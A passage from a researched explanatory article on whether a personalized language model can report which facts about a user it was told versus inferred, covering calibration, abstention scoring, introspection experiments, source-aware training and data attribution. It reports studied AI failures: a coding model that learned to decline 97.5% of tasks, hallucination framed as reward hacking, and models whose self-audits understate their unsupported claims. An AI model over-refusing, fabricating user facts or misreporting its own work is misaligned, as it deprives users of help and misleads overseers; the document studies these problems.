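| 50% | 22 | 8 | 3 | 17 |

The model is perfectly calibrated, with 45 of 50 claims true at 90% confidence and 25 of 50 at 50% confidence. Its confidence separates true claims from false ones fairly well, with an AUC of 0.74. But 30 of the 50 claims at each level are told, so the AUC for separating told claims from the rest is exactly 0.5, and Ingrid can't use the confidence score to find out whether she ever mentioned something.

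A real model's confidence would probably carry some information about whether it recalled or guessed an answer, since repetition in the training data tends to make an answer more probable. The amount of information would depend on the person. If Ingrid's life is easy to guess from a few facts, her model can be confident about many things she never wrote.

### Facts that are stored but hard to recall

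Low confidence doesn't show that a fact is missing from the weights either. Calderon and colleagues tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, using several questions about each fact. To test whether a fact was stored, or "encoded", they had the model complete the original passage eight times and answer a question that follows the passage eight times. The fact counts as encoded if more than half of the gradable answers to either task are correct.

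The test for "knowledge" is stricter. The model must pass the same threshold on all four of a set of questions without the passage. Two ask for the second item in the fact and two ask for the first, such as where a band played its first show and which band first played at that venue. The researchers run this test with and without "thinking", meaning reasoning that the model generates before its final answer. The results give five profiles:

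| Profile | Encoded? | Known without thinking? | Known with thinking? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding failure | No | No | No |
| Recall failure | Yes | No | No |
| Direct recall | Yes | Yes | Not needed |
| Recall with thinking | Yes | No | Yes |
| Inference without encoding | No | No | Yes |

The strongest models tested, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had encoded 95–98% of the facts. Without thinking, they failed to recall 25–33% (the paper's results section gives 26–34%). With thinking, such models recalled 40–65% of the encoded facts that they could not recall directly.

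Rare facts were harder to recall than popular ones. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 94.5% of facts from the least visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages, close to the 99.5% for the most visited fifth. But it could directly recall only 63.3% of the encoded rare facts, compared with 84.6% of the popular ones. Similarly, the model might complete the original message with the cousin's correct birthday but give the wrong date when asked directly.

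"Inference without encoding" is the profile closest to an inferred fact. Calderon and colleagues consider it less reliable than recall and warn that relying on it may encourage hallucinations. They also note that their tests may have missed some encoded facts. The profile doesn't cover every inference, because a model can infer an answer even when it has stored the fact.

### Profiling a user's own documents

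Calderon and colleagues say their automated method for writing the questions may work on other collections of text. A developer could take 200 facts from Ingrid's messages, give the adapted model each chat up to the fact, and see whether it completes the sentence. With two storage questions and four knowledge questions per fact, each answered eight times, one pass would take 9,600 short answers. The developer should also run the storage test with the adapter switched off. If the base model can complete the sentence too, the earlier text probably reveals the answer.

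Personal messages would require changes to the method. The researchers selected facts that don't change over time and that a reader couldn't guess from the earlier text. Ingrid's current city could change, and a reader could guess many details in her chats because her friends had just mentioned them. Reverse questions such as "Who lives in Lyon?" would also have many correct answers, so a developer could drop them or add enough detail to identify Ingrid.

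The test starts from a passage, so it can show which of Ingrid's told facts the adapter has stored. It can't directly check a claim such as "Ingrid has two children", because there is no original message to cut short. If a developer searches her messages and finds nothing to support the claim, that is better evidence that it wasn't told than the test could provide.

### The incentive to guess

Models may guess so readily partly because of how developers score them. Kalai and colleagues argue this in two steps, beginning with training on ordinary text. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can't work out ones it has never seen. If 20% of the birthday facts in a very large text collection appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect a base model to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, because the facts that appear once indicate how many others the collection probably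 missed.

For arbitrary facts of this kind, they prove that with a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where N is the number of training examples, s is the share of them whose question appears only once, m is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, and δ measures one kind of miscalibration. The guarantee is useful for huge collections but not for one person's data. With 10,000 examples, the term with the square root is already 0.90, so the formula guarantees almost nothing about Ingrid's adapter.

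The argument's second step is about tests and applies more directly to her. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a guess with a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave only partial credit. Developers use such scores to choose and tune models, so they may end up favoring models that guess.

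The proposed remedy is to state a confidence target t in the question and subtract t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. If the chance of being right is p, answering has an expected score of

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. With t = 0.75, a wrong answer costs three points. In the invented example, "speaks French" would score 0.92 − 0.08 × 3 = 0.68 on average, so the model should answer. "Two children" would score 0.70 − 0.30 × 3 = −0.20, so it should abstain. It should also abstain on the cousin's birthday, although that claim is told and true.

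Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) reply in *Incentives or Ontology?* that no incentive can remove the cause of confabulation. They argue that a transformer only continues patterns in text and has no way to detect that it lacks a fact, so reliable abstention requires an external system that checks claims. Their evidence comes mainly from their own earlier work on such a system.

The strong form of this reply is hard to reconcile with other results. A model can also continue a text with "I don't know", and Ferrando and colleagues found internal features that separate familiar names from unfamiliar ones and affect whether the model refuses to answer. But a model may well be unable to detect every gap in its own knowledge. Yax and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about wrong answers that a model gives consistently.

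A narrower objection is that the argument doesn't show how much of the problem comes from incentives and how much from missing knowledge. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) tries to separate the two by comparing questions about obscure but real facts with unanswerable ones. The model's ability to answer is about the same for both kinds of question, but the honest answer differs. A version for Ingrid could compare birthdays she mentioned once with birthdays she never mentioned. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) adds that fairer benchmarks would not replace training a model to be honest.

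### What abstaining costs

Abstaining removes wrong answers, but it also removes right ones. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, measured both effects on 4,326 factual questions. Each model answered twice and abstained if it judged its two answers inconsistent. Their published scores give these shares of all questions:

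| Model | Right, before | Right, with abstention | Wrong, before | Wrong, with abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

The method removed more wrong answers than right ones for every model, but it lowered all four accuracy scores. This supports the argument that scoring models on accuracy discourages abstention. The remaining wrong answers must include many that the models gave consistently.

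Training a model to abstain can lead it to decline almost every task. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) describes a coding model that received 1 point for a program that passed its tests, 0.1 for abstaining and 0 for a failure. It learned to decline 97.5% of tasks and passed only 1.5%, for an average of about 0.11 points. If it could have passed more than about 11% of the tasks, it would have scored higher by attempting all of them, so it may have learned a poor strategy.

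Counting only the errors that abstention prevents can also make it look better than it is. *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) tested R-Tuning, an earlier method that fine-tunes models to say when they don't know. The model responded "I don't know" to 74% to 90% of the questions it failed to answer correctly, depending on the dataset. The paper attributes this largely to the model giving that response too often.

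*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that moderate rewards for abstaining significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

A confidence cut-off helps only if confidence still tracks accuracy. Fu and colleagues had another model, Qwen3-8B, answer only the questions on which it was more confident. This barely improved its accuracy, either before or after ordinary fine-tuning. Stricter cut-offs did raise accuracy after the researchers trained the model's confidence separately.

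Abstaining has another drawback for Ingrid. If the perfectly calibrated model withholds all 50 of its less confident claims, it avoids 25 false claims but loses 25 true ones, 22 of which were told. Of the 50 claims it still makes, 20 were not told, so that share is still 40%.

A developer could instead train the model to abstain when the user has not stated a claim, as Magister and colleagues did with questions about topics that had not come up. If Ingrid speaks French but never wrote that she does, the model should learn to answer that she speaks French if the training labels depend on truth, but that she never mentioned it if they depend on what she wrote.

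## Asking the model where it got a fact

Ingrid could also just ask her model. If it claims that she has two children, she can reply "Did I tell you that?" and get an answer in seconds, without example statements, probes or cut-offs. But the answer comes from the same model as the claim, so it needs checking too, and even a correct answer may be right by accident.

### What would make the answer informative

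Suppose the model answers "yes, you told me" whenever its confidence in a claim is above 0.8. In the earlier invented example with five claims, it would correctly answer "yes" for Lyon and the marathon and "no" for the children, but it would be wrong about French and the birthday. It would get three out of five right using only how plausible each claim was, though a reader might mistake that result for some memory of sources.

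A tester needs claims that are equally plausible and differ only in whether the training data contain them. Otherwise, the model's answers may reflect only plausibility. If the model answers "yes" for 80% of the claims in the data and 80% of those not in the data, its answers don't help tell the two groups apart. If it answers "yes" for 80% of the first group and 20% of the second, a "yes" multiplies the odds that a claim was in the data by four. For Ingrid's 100 claims, 60 of which were in the data, a "yes" would raise that chance from 60% to 86%.

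An informative answer therefore has to depend on how the model produced the claim. Research on introspection in language models uses similar definitions. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) counts a self-report as introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and a causal process links that state to the report. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, sets four conditions:

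1. Accuracy: the description is true.
2. Grounding: the description would change if the internal state were different.
3. Internality: the link between state and description runs inside the model, not through text it has already written.
4. Metacognitive representation: the model registers that it is in the state before it reports it. A model with a strong tendency to output "love" might complete "I am thinking about" with "love" without meeting this condition.

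A report can be accurate without being grounded. A model may correctly describe itself as a transformer only because its training text described it that way. "You mentioned it in a message" could likewise be a stock phrase, learned from chats in which people really had mentioned things.

*Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) tracked what two families of open models said about their own minds across 66 checkpoints and several later training stages. Fine-tuning on example answers made first-person AI language the default, but the statements still varied with how the question was framed, not with the model's internal state. The statements were about consciousness rather than facts about users, but training could produce a fluent "you told me" in the same way.

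### Auditing a profile against three facts

Ingrid's question is easiest when the model can look up the answer. MirageBench, which Sun and colleagues introduced in *The Personalization Mirage*, has 150 fictional users with three first-person statements each. Twelve models received the statements in their prompts and did six tasks for every user. A separate model then sorted the resulting 143,616 claims into the four classes, from grounded to fabricated.

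Depending on the model, 35% to 49% of claims were unsupported, meaning they were stereotypes or fabrications, and 24% to 31% restated something the user had said. The share of unsupported claims varied by task, from 27% for choosing a birthday gift to 48% for writing a letter of recommendation and 58% for describing the user's home.

Some of these tasks invite invention. Asking a model to describe what it thinks someone's apartment looks like is asking for a guess, and a convincing letter of recommendation needs achievements that three casual remarks don't supply. The prompt also told the models to be specific and personalized, and the scoring was strict. It counted even claims that the request implied, such as that someone who asks for a weekend itinerary is planning a trip. A direct question such as "Does Ingrid have children?" might produce far fewer inventions.

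After each task, the same model got its response back together with the three statements, listed every claim it had made about the user and put each into one of the four classes. These are the results for five of the models:

| Model | Unsupported claims, by its own audit | Unsupported claims, by the separate judge | AUC within the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 13.0% | 48.7% | 0.58 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 20.1% | 45.1% | 0.65 |
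| Gemini 3 Flash | 41.1% | 41.1% | 0.76 |
| GPT-5.5 | 46.4% | 38.5% | 0.80 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 58.2% | 43.1% | 0.81 |

Across all 12 models, the two percentages had a rank correlation of −0.60, so models that reported fewer unsupported claims tended to make more of them. The 95% interval, −0.90 to +0.06, includes zero, so there may be no true relationship. Without Qwen3-8B and GPT-4o-mini, the correlation in the published figures weakens to −0.33. Sun and colleagues suggest that some models apply the labels more leniently. Either way, the fact that a model reports few unsupported claims isn't a good reason for a developer to choose it for Ingrid.

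Gemini 3 Flash's two percentages match exactly, but this could be a coincidence, because the audit and the judge may have flagged different claims. They also divided the responses into claims differently. GPT-5.5's audits listed about 34 claims per response, while the judge found 12.

The last column measures how well a model's audit picks out its own worse responses, meaning those where the judge found an above-median share of unsupported claims. The AUC ranged from 0.58 to 0.83 across the 12 models. The test scored whole responses, although Sun and colleagues describe it as ranking a model's claims. Some of the success may come from differences between tasks, because a model that audits every apartment description more harshly than every gift idea would do well without finding any specific invention. An audit like this could warn Ingrid that one profile is less reliable than another, but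 it hasn't been shown to identify "two children" as the problem.

The models did much better when asked to separate the two kinds of claim from the start. When they were told to list what they could infer from the three statements and mark each item as directly stated or inferred, the judge found only 0.7% to 4.6% of items incorrect. But in all of these tests the models could reread the statements, and Ingrid's adapter has no such text to consult.

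### Which words did the model write itself?

A model may also have to remember who contributed what earlier in a conversation. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard, 2026) studied this by adapting a psychological test of reality monitoring. Six open models were given pairs of related words. For half of the pairs, the model received both words and had to copy the second. For the other half, it received only the first word and had to make up the second. It then had to label the second word "external" or "internal" and rate its confidence from 1 to 6.

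In the first experiment, the source question came immediately after each pair. All six models correctly identified 100% of their own words, but their accuracy on the words they had been given varied. Gemma 3 12B got only 47.9% of those right when the steps came in separate turns. It answered "internal" about three-quarters of the time, so its perfect score on its own words is due in large part to its bias toward that answer.

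Some wrong answers about the source followed from an earlier copying mistake. Gemma 3 12B often wrote a different word from the one it was given, which makes "internal" a defensible answer. Across the models, such copying failures were the strongest predictor of a wrong source. They don't explain all the errors, though. In the multi-turn version, Gemma 3 12B named the right source for only 53.5% of the words it had copied correctly.

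In the second experiment, the models went through a block of 10 or 20 pairs before any source questions. The advantage for their own words then reversed:

| | Given words identified | Own words identified | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without feedback | 76.3% | 38.5% | 57.4% |
| With feedback | 56.5% | 56.7% | 56.6% |

Guessing would average 50%. Telling the models whether they had been right removed the imbalance between the columns but left the average almost unchanged, so the feedback changed which answers they tended to give more than what they could distinguish.

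The averages hide large differences, which Ranjan and colleagues measured with a statistic that takes out such habits:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

The score is z(H) − z(F), where H is the share of the model's own words that it labels "internal", F is the share of given words that it labels "internal", and z converts a share into standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve. Guessing gives a score of 0, and shares of 84% for H and 16% for F give about 2. Without feedback, most models scored near 0, but Llama 3.3 70B reached 2.01 with the shorter block. With feedback, its score rose to 2.28.

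Llama's confidence also became misleading under feedback. It tended to be higher when a source judgment was wrong, with an AUC of 0.34 for separating right judgments from wrong ones by confidence. Gemma 3 12B's d′ fell to −0.95, which means it mostly swapped the two answers. If Ingrid corrects her model each time it misattributes something, its later attributions won't necessarily improve, and its stated confidence may be a poor guide to which ones are right.

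These results concern information in the conversation, not in the weights, and the "delay" was only a few dozen turns. Ranjan and colleagues also left the context length at the software's default. If that was short, the earliest pairs may have dropped out of the prompt, and some of the errors would be due to the setting rather than an inability of the model. Still, a model that mistakes its own words for the user's could easily treat its own remark about two children as something Ingrid said.

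### What a source report depends on

High accuracy wouldn't show how a model arrives at its reports of where a fact came from. *Context or Knowledge* (Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues, 2026) studied this by changing a model's internal state between its answer and the question about the source.

As a model processes text, it stores two lists of numbers, a key and a value, for each token at each layer. Later tokens use these through attention. This store, the KV cache, holds information about the preceding text as well as the words themselves, so the keys and values for "What is the capital of France?" differ depending on which document came before it.

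In each run, one of four models read a one-sentence document and answered a question. With "The capital of France is Tokyo" in the prompt, it answered "Tokyo" and reported the document as its source. With a sentence about snow, it answered "Paris" and reported its own knowledge. The researchers considered three explanations for these reports:

1. The model rereads the document when asked about the source.
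2. The model compares the answer with what it knows, and attributes "Tokyo" to the document because it conflicts with that knowledge.
3. The model uses a trace that answering the question left in the cache.

They tested these explanations by editing the cache after the answer was complete:

| Change to the cache | Source reports that changed |
|---|---|
| Remove a false document, or replace it with an irrelevant one | 0% |
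| Replace an irrelevant document with one that states the answer | 0% |
| Replace the stored question and answer with those from a run with a different kind of document | 100% |
| Replace them with those from a run with the same kind of document | 0% |

The first two rows count against rereading. The models could quote the new document when asked, but it did not change their reports. The third row counts against the second explanation, because the two runs had identical questions and answers. For example, both might have answered "Paris", one after reading that Paris is the capital and the other after reading about snow. When the researchers copied the stored state from the first run into the second, the model reported the document as its source, even though that document was still about snow. With ordinary Wikipedia paragraphs as documents, 97.2% to 100% of reports followed the copied state.

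Afendulev and colleagues then located much of the trace. For each layer, they found a direction in the cache by averaging the difference between runs with supporting documents and runs with irrelevant ones. In the two smaller models, copying only the components along these directions changed 97.9% and 100% of reports, while copying everything else changed almost none. Pushing the values along the same directions while the model was still answering also changed which source it used in 51% to 85% of cases, even though the instructions favored the other source.

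With the wording held fixed, these reports still changed with the process that had produced the answer, which a report based on plausibility would not do. The study is therefore the best evidence that a model's report about a source can be more than a guess from the wording.

It is not evidence that such reports are generally accurate. The researchers kept only runs in which the model gave both the expected answer and the expected report. At least 92% of runs qualified in nearly every condition, but the facts were simple and the source question was always worded the same way. The trace may also record only that a supporting document was present, not that the model used it. If Ingrid's notes are in the prompt and her adapter has learned the same fact, "it's in your notes" might be true even if the model didn't get its answer from them.

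A bigger limit for Ingrid is that the models chose between two labels, the document and their own knowledge. In a conversation with her adapter and no notes in the prompt, Lyon, French and the two children would all count as the model's own knowledge. The trace separates the prompt from the weights, so it doesn't address her question about differences within the weights.

A related experiment suggests that a model may consult its earlier state only when asked. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) gave Llama 3.1 70B open-ended requests such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting". In some runs they wrote the first words of its reply, such as "Haggis is", and they then asked the model whether its reply had been prefilled. In five subject areas where it usually detected the prefilling, they replaced the stored state of the request with that of a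 request specifically about the prefilled item, such as haggis. The probability of a "prefilled" verdict, which had been between 0.56 and 0.99, fell to below 0.01 in four areas and to 0.16 in the fifth.

The replacement worked even after the reply was finished, so the model apparently compares its stored plan with the text just before giving its verdict. Asvin G. and Lindsey also found a separate sign of self-recognition: large models make less spread-out predictions when continuing their own text. The "prefilled" verdict didn't depend on the internal signal of surprise that contributes to this effect. Similarly, Ingrid's adapter could contain traces of training that probes detect but that don't affect its answer when she asks.

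### How far models can report their own activations

Other experiments add a concept to a model's activations and test whether the model can report it. Lindsey took the activations for "Tell me about bread", subtracted the average for other words and added the difference while the model processed an unrelated prompt, which explained that someone might inject a thought and asked whether the model detected one. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed and correctly named the concept in about 20% of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported an injected thought.

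Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to Ingrid's question. The model read a sentence and had to name a word that came to mind, but Lindsey forced the reply to be an unrelated word such as "bread". When asked whether it had meant to say that, the model usually said it was an accident. When Lindsey injected the concept of bread into the activations before the reply, the model more often said it had meant the word and made up a reason. Injecting the concept after the reply had no such effect. The model's answer depended on its earlier internal state, as it should, but was still false. If an invented fact about Ingrid leaves the same kind of state as a recalled one, the model could sincerely misreport it in the same way.

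Researchers have raised several objections to reading the injection results as introspection, including that an injection might simply make "yes" more likely. Lindsey found no increase in "yes" answers to unrelated questions, but *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) cites other work in which a general shift toward "yes" explained part of the effect. Its test avoids this problem by injecting a concept at one of ten positions and asking which one, with "none" as an option. Three open models named the right position in 44% to 66% of trials on average, compared with 10% for guessing among the positions. However, Zou and colleagues had selected the concepts that worked best, and one model correctly answered "none" in only 63% of trials without an injection.

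The detection may also carry little information about content. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the experiment on large open models and found that the models could detect that something was unusual but could not reliably identify what it was. Their wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete words such as "apple". Similarly, a model for Ingrid could report that something about a claim is off, but not whether it inferred the claim, invented it or took it from a message by Tomas.

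Framing also matters a great deal. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) found that a Qwen model with 32 billion weights reported only 0.3% of injections by default. After it read a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, it reported 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6%. The model had carried information about the injections even when it didn't report them, but the signal weakened in its last layers. Framing can also mislead. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) tested whether models could report their temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. Models asked to write a "crazy" sentence often reported a high temperature when it was low, because they judged by the visible text. "Did I tell you that?" and "Are you guessing?" could therefore get different answers about the same claim.

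A further objection is that a different model might identify the source of a claim just as well. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the evidence for privileged access mixed. In one study, a model fine-tuned to predict its own behavior did so better than a second model trained on the same behavior. In another, models' judgments about grammar matched their own word probabilities no better than other models' probabilities. Ingrid could make a similar comparison by showing a different model only her question and the claim. If it guesses "told" or "not told" as accurately as her own model does, asking her own model adds nothing.

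### Reports about what is in the weights

Fine-tuned models can describe some of what training changed in them, though mostly tendencies rather than facts. *Self-Interpretability* (2025) tested how accurately GPT-4o could report the weight it gave different attributes when choosing for imaginary people. The reported weights had a correlation of 0.46 with the weights implied by its choices. Training it on such reports raised the correlation to 0.71 for people and decisions not included in that training.

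*Introspection Adapters* (2026) describes a method that a developer might adapt for Ingrid. The researchers fine-tuned many copies of a model, each with its own adapter for one known behavior. They then trained a single extra adapter to make every copy state its behavior, and tested it on copies left out of that training. A developer could similarly train adapters for many fictional people, train an extra adapter to report whether a given fact was in each person's data, and then apply it to Ingrid's adapter. This may be much harder, since a behavior affects a large share of a model's outputs and a fact may affect only a few.

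Such reports need careful scoring because generic answers are often right. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) argues that what deployed models say about themselves is mostly generic. Language models behave alike in many ways, so a description of a typical model will fit most of them. For this reason, the paper scores only the part of a model's behavior that differs from other models'. For Ingrid, the equivalent would be to ignore claims that anyone would guess, such as that she has mentioned where she lives, and score the surprising ones.

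*Do Large Language Models Know How Much They Know?* (2025) comes closer to personal facts. It fine-tuned models on diary entries by fictitious people, with a random number of entries per person and each entry as a separate document. The models then had to recall all of one person's entries. A model that stops at the right number must have some information about where its knowledge of that person ends. Some models could do this once they were large enough and had enough training data, but others of the same size could not. The test didn't measure whether models could tell if a single statement came from a diary. It did measure whether they stopped in the right place, which Deng's adapters failed to do when they answered questions about missing facts.

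Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained a model to report the stage in which it had learned an alias, so a model's answers can reflect information about its training. But the facts that Slocum and colleagues implanted mostly persisted despite a warning that training had included something false, so telling Ingrid's model to be skeptical is unlikely to help.

No one appears to have published a test of whether a model can report which facts in its weights it was told and which it inferred. Magister and colleagues came closest by asking whether a topic had come up, but the topics for which the right answer was "no" were neither mentioned in the conversations nor implied by the data. The experiment with made-up people, cities and languages that would test membership inference on implied facts could also test this. A researcher would select people whose language the model gives correctly, whether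 the training text stated it or only implied it, and ask the model whether the text stated it. Asking the base model the same questions would show how well a model can answer from plausibility alone.

The result could well be negative. In the two-person example based on Huang and colleagues' simplified model, the inferred entry for "French" was an exact copy of the told one. If large models store implied facts the same way, the stored states for a told fact and an inferred one could be identical, and then no wording of Ingrid's question would let the model tell them apart.

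## Recording sources during training or outside the model

If a model stores told and inferred facts in the same way, a developer needs another way to tell them apart. The developer can record where each fact came from in advance, by training the model to cite its sources, storing each fact as a separate edit, or keeping a log of what Ingrid said. A developer who still has the training text can also try to trace an answer back to it.

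### Teaching a model to cite its training data

In *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024) gave every training document an identifier and taught a model to follow each answer with the identifier of the document that contained it. They wrote 100,000 short documents with facts about fictional people, such as where someone studied. Each document mixed facts about several people, and each fact appeared in only one document. The identifiers combined parts of the people's surnames, as in "bro-goo-aus-joh".

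The researchers first trained a model with 1.1 billion parameters on all the documents with their identifiers. They then trained it to answer questions and cite sources using half of the documents, and tested it on the other half.

Placing the identifier once, at the start or end of a document, worked poorly. The model apparently linked it to the document as a whole, while each question concerned a single fact. When the identifier followed every sentence, the model answered 88.8% of the questions correctly and cited the right document for 47.3% of those correct answers. Repeating the identifier increased the training text by about 80% and made the model worse at predicting ordinary text.

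The model also needed several copies of each document, each with the sentences in a different order. Repeating the facts in other documents improved its answers but not its citations.

The software let the model output only identifiers that existed, so the other 52.7% of correct answers cited a real document that did not contain the fact.

Real documents are harder. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Cite Pretrain*, used document titles as identifiers and again allowed only real ones. They added synthetic questions and answers that trained the model in both directions, from a title to the document's facts and from a fact to its title. This synthetic text was about seven times as long as the original documents. These are the shares of correct citations for a model with 7 billion weights:

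| Documents | Title after every fact | With synthetic questions |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 20.5% | 30.9% |
| Web pages | 11.2% | 29.3% |
| Scientific papers | 2.5% | 32.6% |
| New fictional documents | 2.5% | 24.4% |

Even with the better method, 67% to 76% of citations named a real document that did not count as support. The true share may be somewhat lower, because only one document counted as correct for each question about the papers and the fictional documents.

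In a further test on the fictional documents, the model named the right title 95.2% of the time when it saw the full document, but only 54.2% of the time when it saw a question and its own answer. Extra passes over the original documents, without synthetic questions, raised accuracy with the full document from 27.0% to 74.6% but lowered accuracy with a question and answer from 7.8% to 6.0%. An adapter could therefore learn to match Ingrid's messages to their numbers and still be unable to cite them for its own claims.

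If Ingrid's model had to cite a message after every answer, it would also give a real message number for "Ingrid has two children". She could open the message and see that it doesn't mention children, but that would be only weak evidence that she never wrote the claim, since Khalifa and colleagues' model cited the wrong document for more than half of its correct answers. For "Ingrid speaks French", the model might cite her message about moving to Lyon. That citation would be sensible, but it wouldn't show whether the message states the claim or only suggests it. A developer could add training examples with "no source" or "inferred from" as the right answer.

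Newer systems may make such labels easier to add. *Internalizer* (2026) generates adapters directly from documents and tags each piece of text with a document number and position because later citation is likely to need them.

### Storing each fact as a separate edit

Bojie Li's *User as Engram* (June 2026) stores a user's facts in an extra memory table, separate from the rest of the model. As the model reads, a fixed formula turns the last few tokens into the addresses of rows in the table, and the model adds the contents of those rows to its activations. To store the name of a user's doctor, the developer changes about 16 rows at the addresses for "My doctor's name is Dr." and leaves everything else unchanged.

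In a test with 16 facts, the edits left activations exactly unchanged at every position except the end of the trigger phrase. An adapter trained on one of the facts changed activations at every position and layer.

The table can store facts but not the skill of reasoning with them, so Li adds one adapter that all users share. Its training data come from other users and show how to answer questions from facts in the prompt. Li compared six set-ups on 20 fictional users, using a model with 1.2 billion weights. Indirect questions require the model to use a fact instead of just repeating it:

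| Set-up | Indirect questions answered | Extra loss on unrelated text (bits per byte) |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | about 19% | 0 |
| One adapter per user | 6% | 1.78 |
| Edits only | 23% | 0.00005 |
| One adapter per user, plus edits | worse than the base model for 18 of 20 users | 1.82 |
| Shared adapter only | less than 44% | 0.39 |
| Shared adapter, plus edits | 44% | 0.39 |

On direct questions, the last set-up scored 100% and the per-user adapters scored 99%. On indirect questions, they averaged 41% and 7%, respectively, over three training runs.

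The per-user adapters did so badly partly because the base model was weak. On four stronger models that already followed instructions, similar adapters improved answers to indirect questions by 9 to 22 percentage points on average. The edits also depend heavily on wording. A fact stored under one phrase came up for only half the phrasings tested, so a developer has to store it again for each wording a user might choose.

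### What switching off an edit can show

A developer can remove the rows for one fact, ask the same question again and put the rows back. Suppose Ingrid's edits include her move to Lyon but nothing about languages. If the model stops answering "French" when the Lyon edit is removed, the answer depended on that edit. The list of edits has no entry for "French", so the model probably inferred it. Together, the removal test and the list show more than any test on an ordinary adapter can.

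If the answer stays the same, the result is harder to interpret. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026), which similarly removes pieces of information from a prompt, counts a piece as non-influential if it only reinforces an answer the model would have given anyway. The base model might guess "French" from something else in the question, even if the edit also supports that answer.

Inferences from several facts are even harder to trace. Suppose Ingrid's edits also include a job at a French school. If either fact alone is enough for the model to answer "French", switching off one edit at a time won't change the answer, and the developer might wrongly conclude that neither matters. Testing every combination of two edits takes four runs, but ten edits would take 1,024. If the answer needs both facts, switching off either one removes it, but this doesn't show how the model combined them.

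Such inferences may also be rare in this system. Li stored pairs such as "my doctor is Patel" and "Patel works at Globex" and asked where the doctor works. The edited model correctly answered 90.6% of questions that ended in the same words as the second fact, but only 12.9% of those that required combining both facts.

Removing rows may also disturb other facts, because Li's method for storing many facts adjusts all of a user's rows together. Switching off an edit also cannot show whether Ingrid stated the fact or the developer stored one of the assistant's guesses.

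### Tracing an answer back to the training text

With an ordinary adapter, the nearest equivalent to switching off an edit is retraining without a message. If training takes ten minutes, leaving out each of 10,000 messages in turn would take about ten weeks. Leaving out every message that mentions Lyon takes only one run, although the developer should repeat it because results vary between runs. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) used about 5,700 GPU-hours (hours on one graphics chip) to check its results by retraining.

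Influence functions estimate the result without retraining:

influence(z, q) = ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here z is a training text, q is the model's answer and L is the loss. Each ∇L lists how the loss would change with each weight, and H describes how those rates vary as the weights change. The score is high if training on z changes the weights in a way that also makes q more probable. H is far too large to compute for a language model, so every practical method approximates it.

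The results are still modest. In Sindlinger and colleagues' tests, at most 35% of the ten highest-ranked sentences for a fact contained both of the entities that the fact links. For the model trained on Wikipedia, the figure was at most 26%. The experiments took 1,730 GPU-hours, even though the models were small.

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, studied a case closer to Ingrid's. They trained adapters on made-up facts, so they knew which documents each fact came from. For a fact with N documents, they measured what share of those documents an attribution method ranked in its top N. For one popular method, TRAK, the share fell from about 90% with one document per fact to below 10% with 50. Attribution could fail in the same way on Ingrid's forty messages about Lyon.

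This is partly because each token's contribution to the influence score includes the same factor of 1 − p that EZ-MIA relies on, where p is the token's probability. A model that has learned Ingrid's city well might give "Lyon" a probability of 0.99, so its factor is 0.01, while an unimportant word with a probability of 0.3 has a factor of 0.7. The word that matters most therefore contributes very little to the score, and averaging over the whole document dilutes its contribution further.

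Yu and colleagues removed this factor and counted only the highest-scoring tokens in each document. Across six methods, the share of correct documents rose by 35 to 72 percentage points. They also tested removing the factor alone on another set of facts, by deleting the highest-ranked documents and retraining. With TRAK, accuracy fell by 40% with the change and 8% without it, so the documents ranked highest after the change mattered much more.

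These tests used single-token answers, and developers would not know in advance how many tokens to count. Plain keyword search also did well throughout, because the made-up facts contained distinctive words. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone could pick whichever attribution method supports the claim they want to make.

Text tracing is much faster. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) searches all 4.6 trillion tokens of a model's training data for exact matches with its output. It sorts every position in the data in advance, alphabetically by the text that starts there, so it can find the longest match with one lookup. Tracing an answer of about 450 tokens takes around 4.5 seconds.

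Searching Ingrid's messages would take far less time, but exact matches could mislead her. "Ingrid lives in Lyon" shares no two-word phrase with "I moved to Lyon in March". The phrase "has two children" might also match a message about Tomas word for word. Liu and colleagues caution that a match does not show that the document caused the output or supports it.

### Why an inferred fact depends on text that never states it

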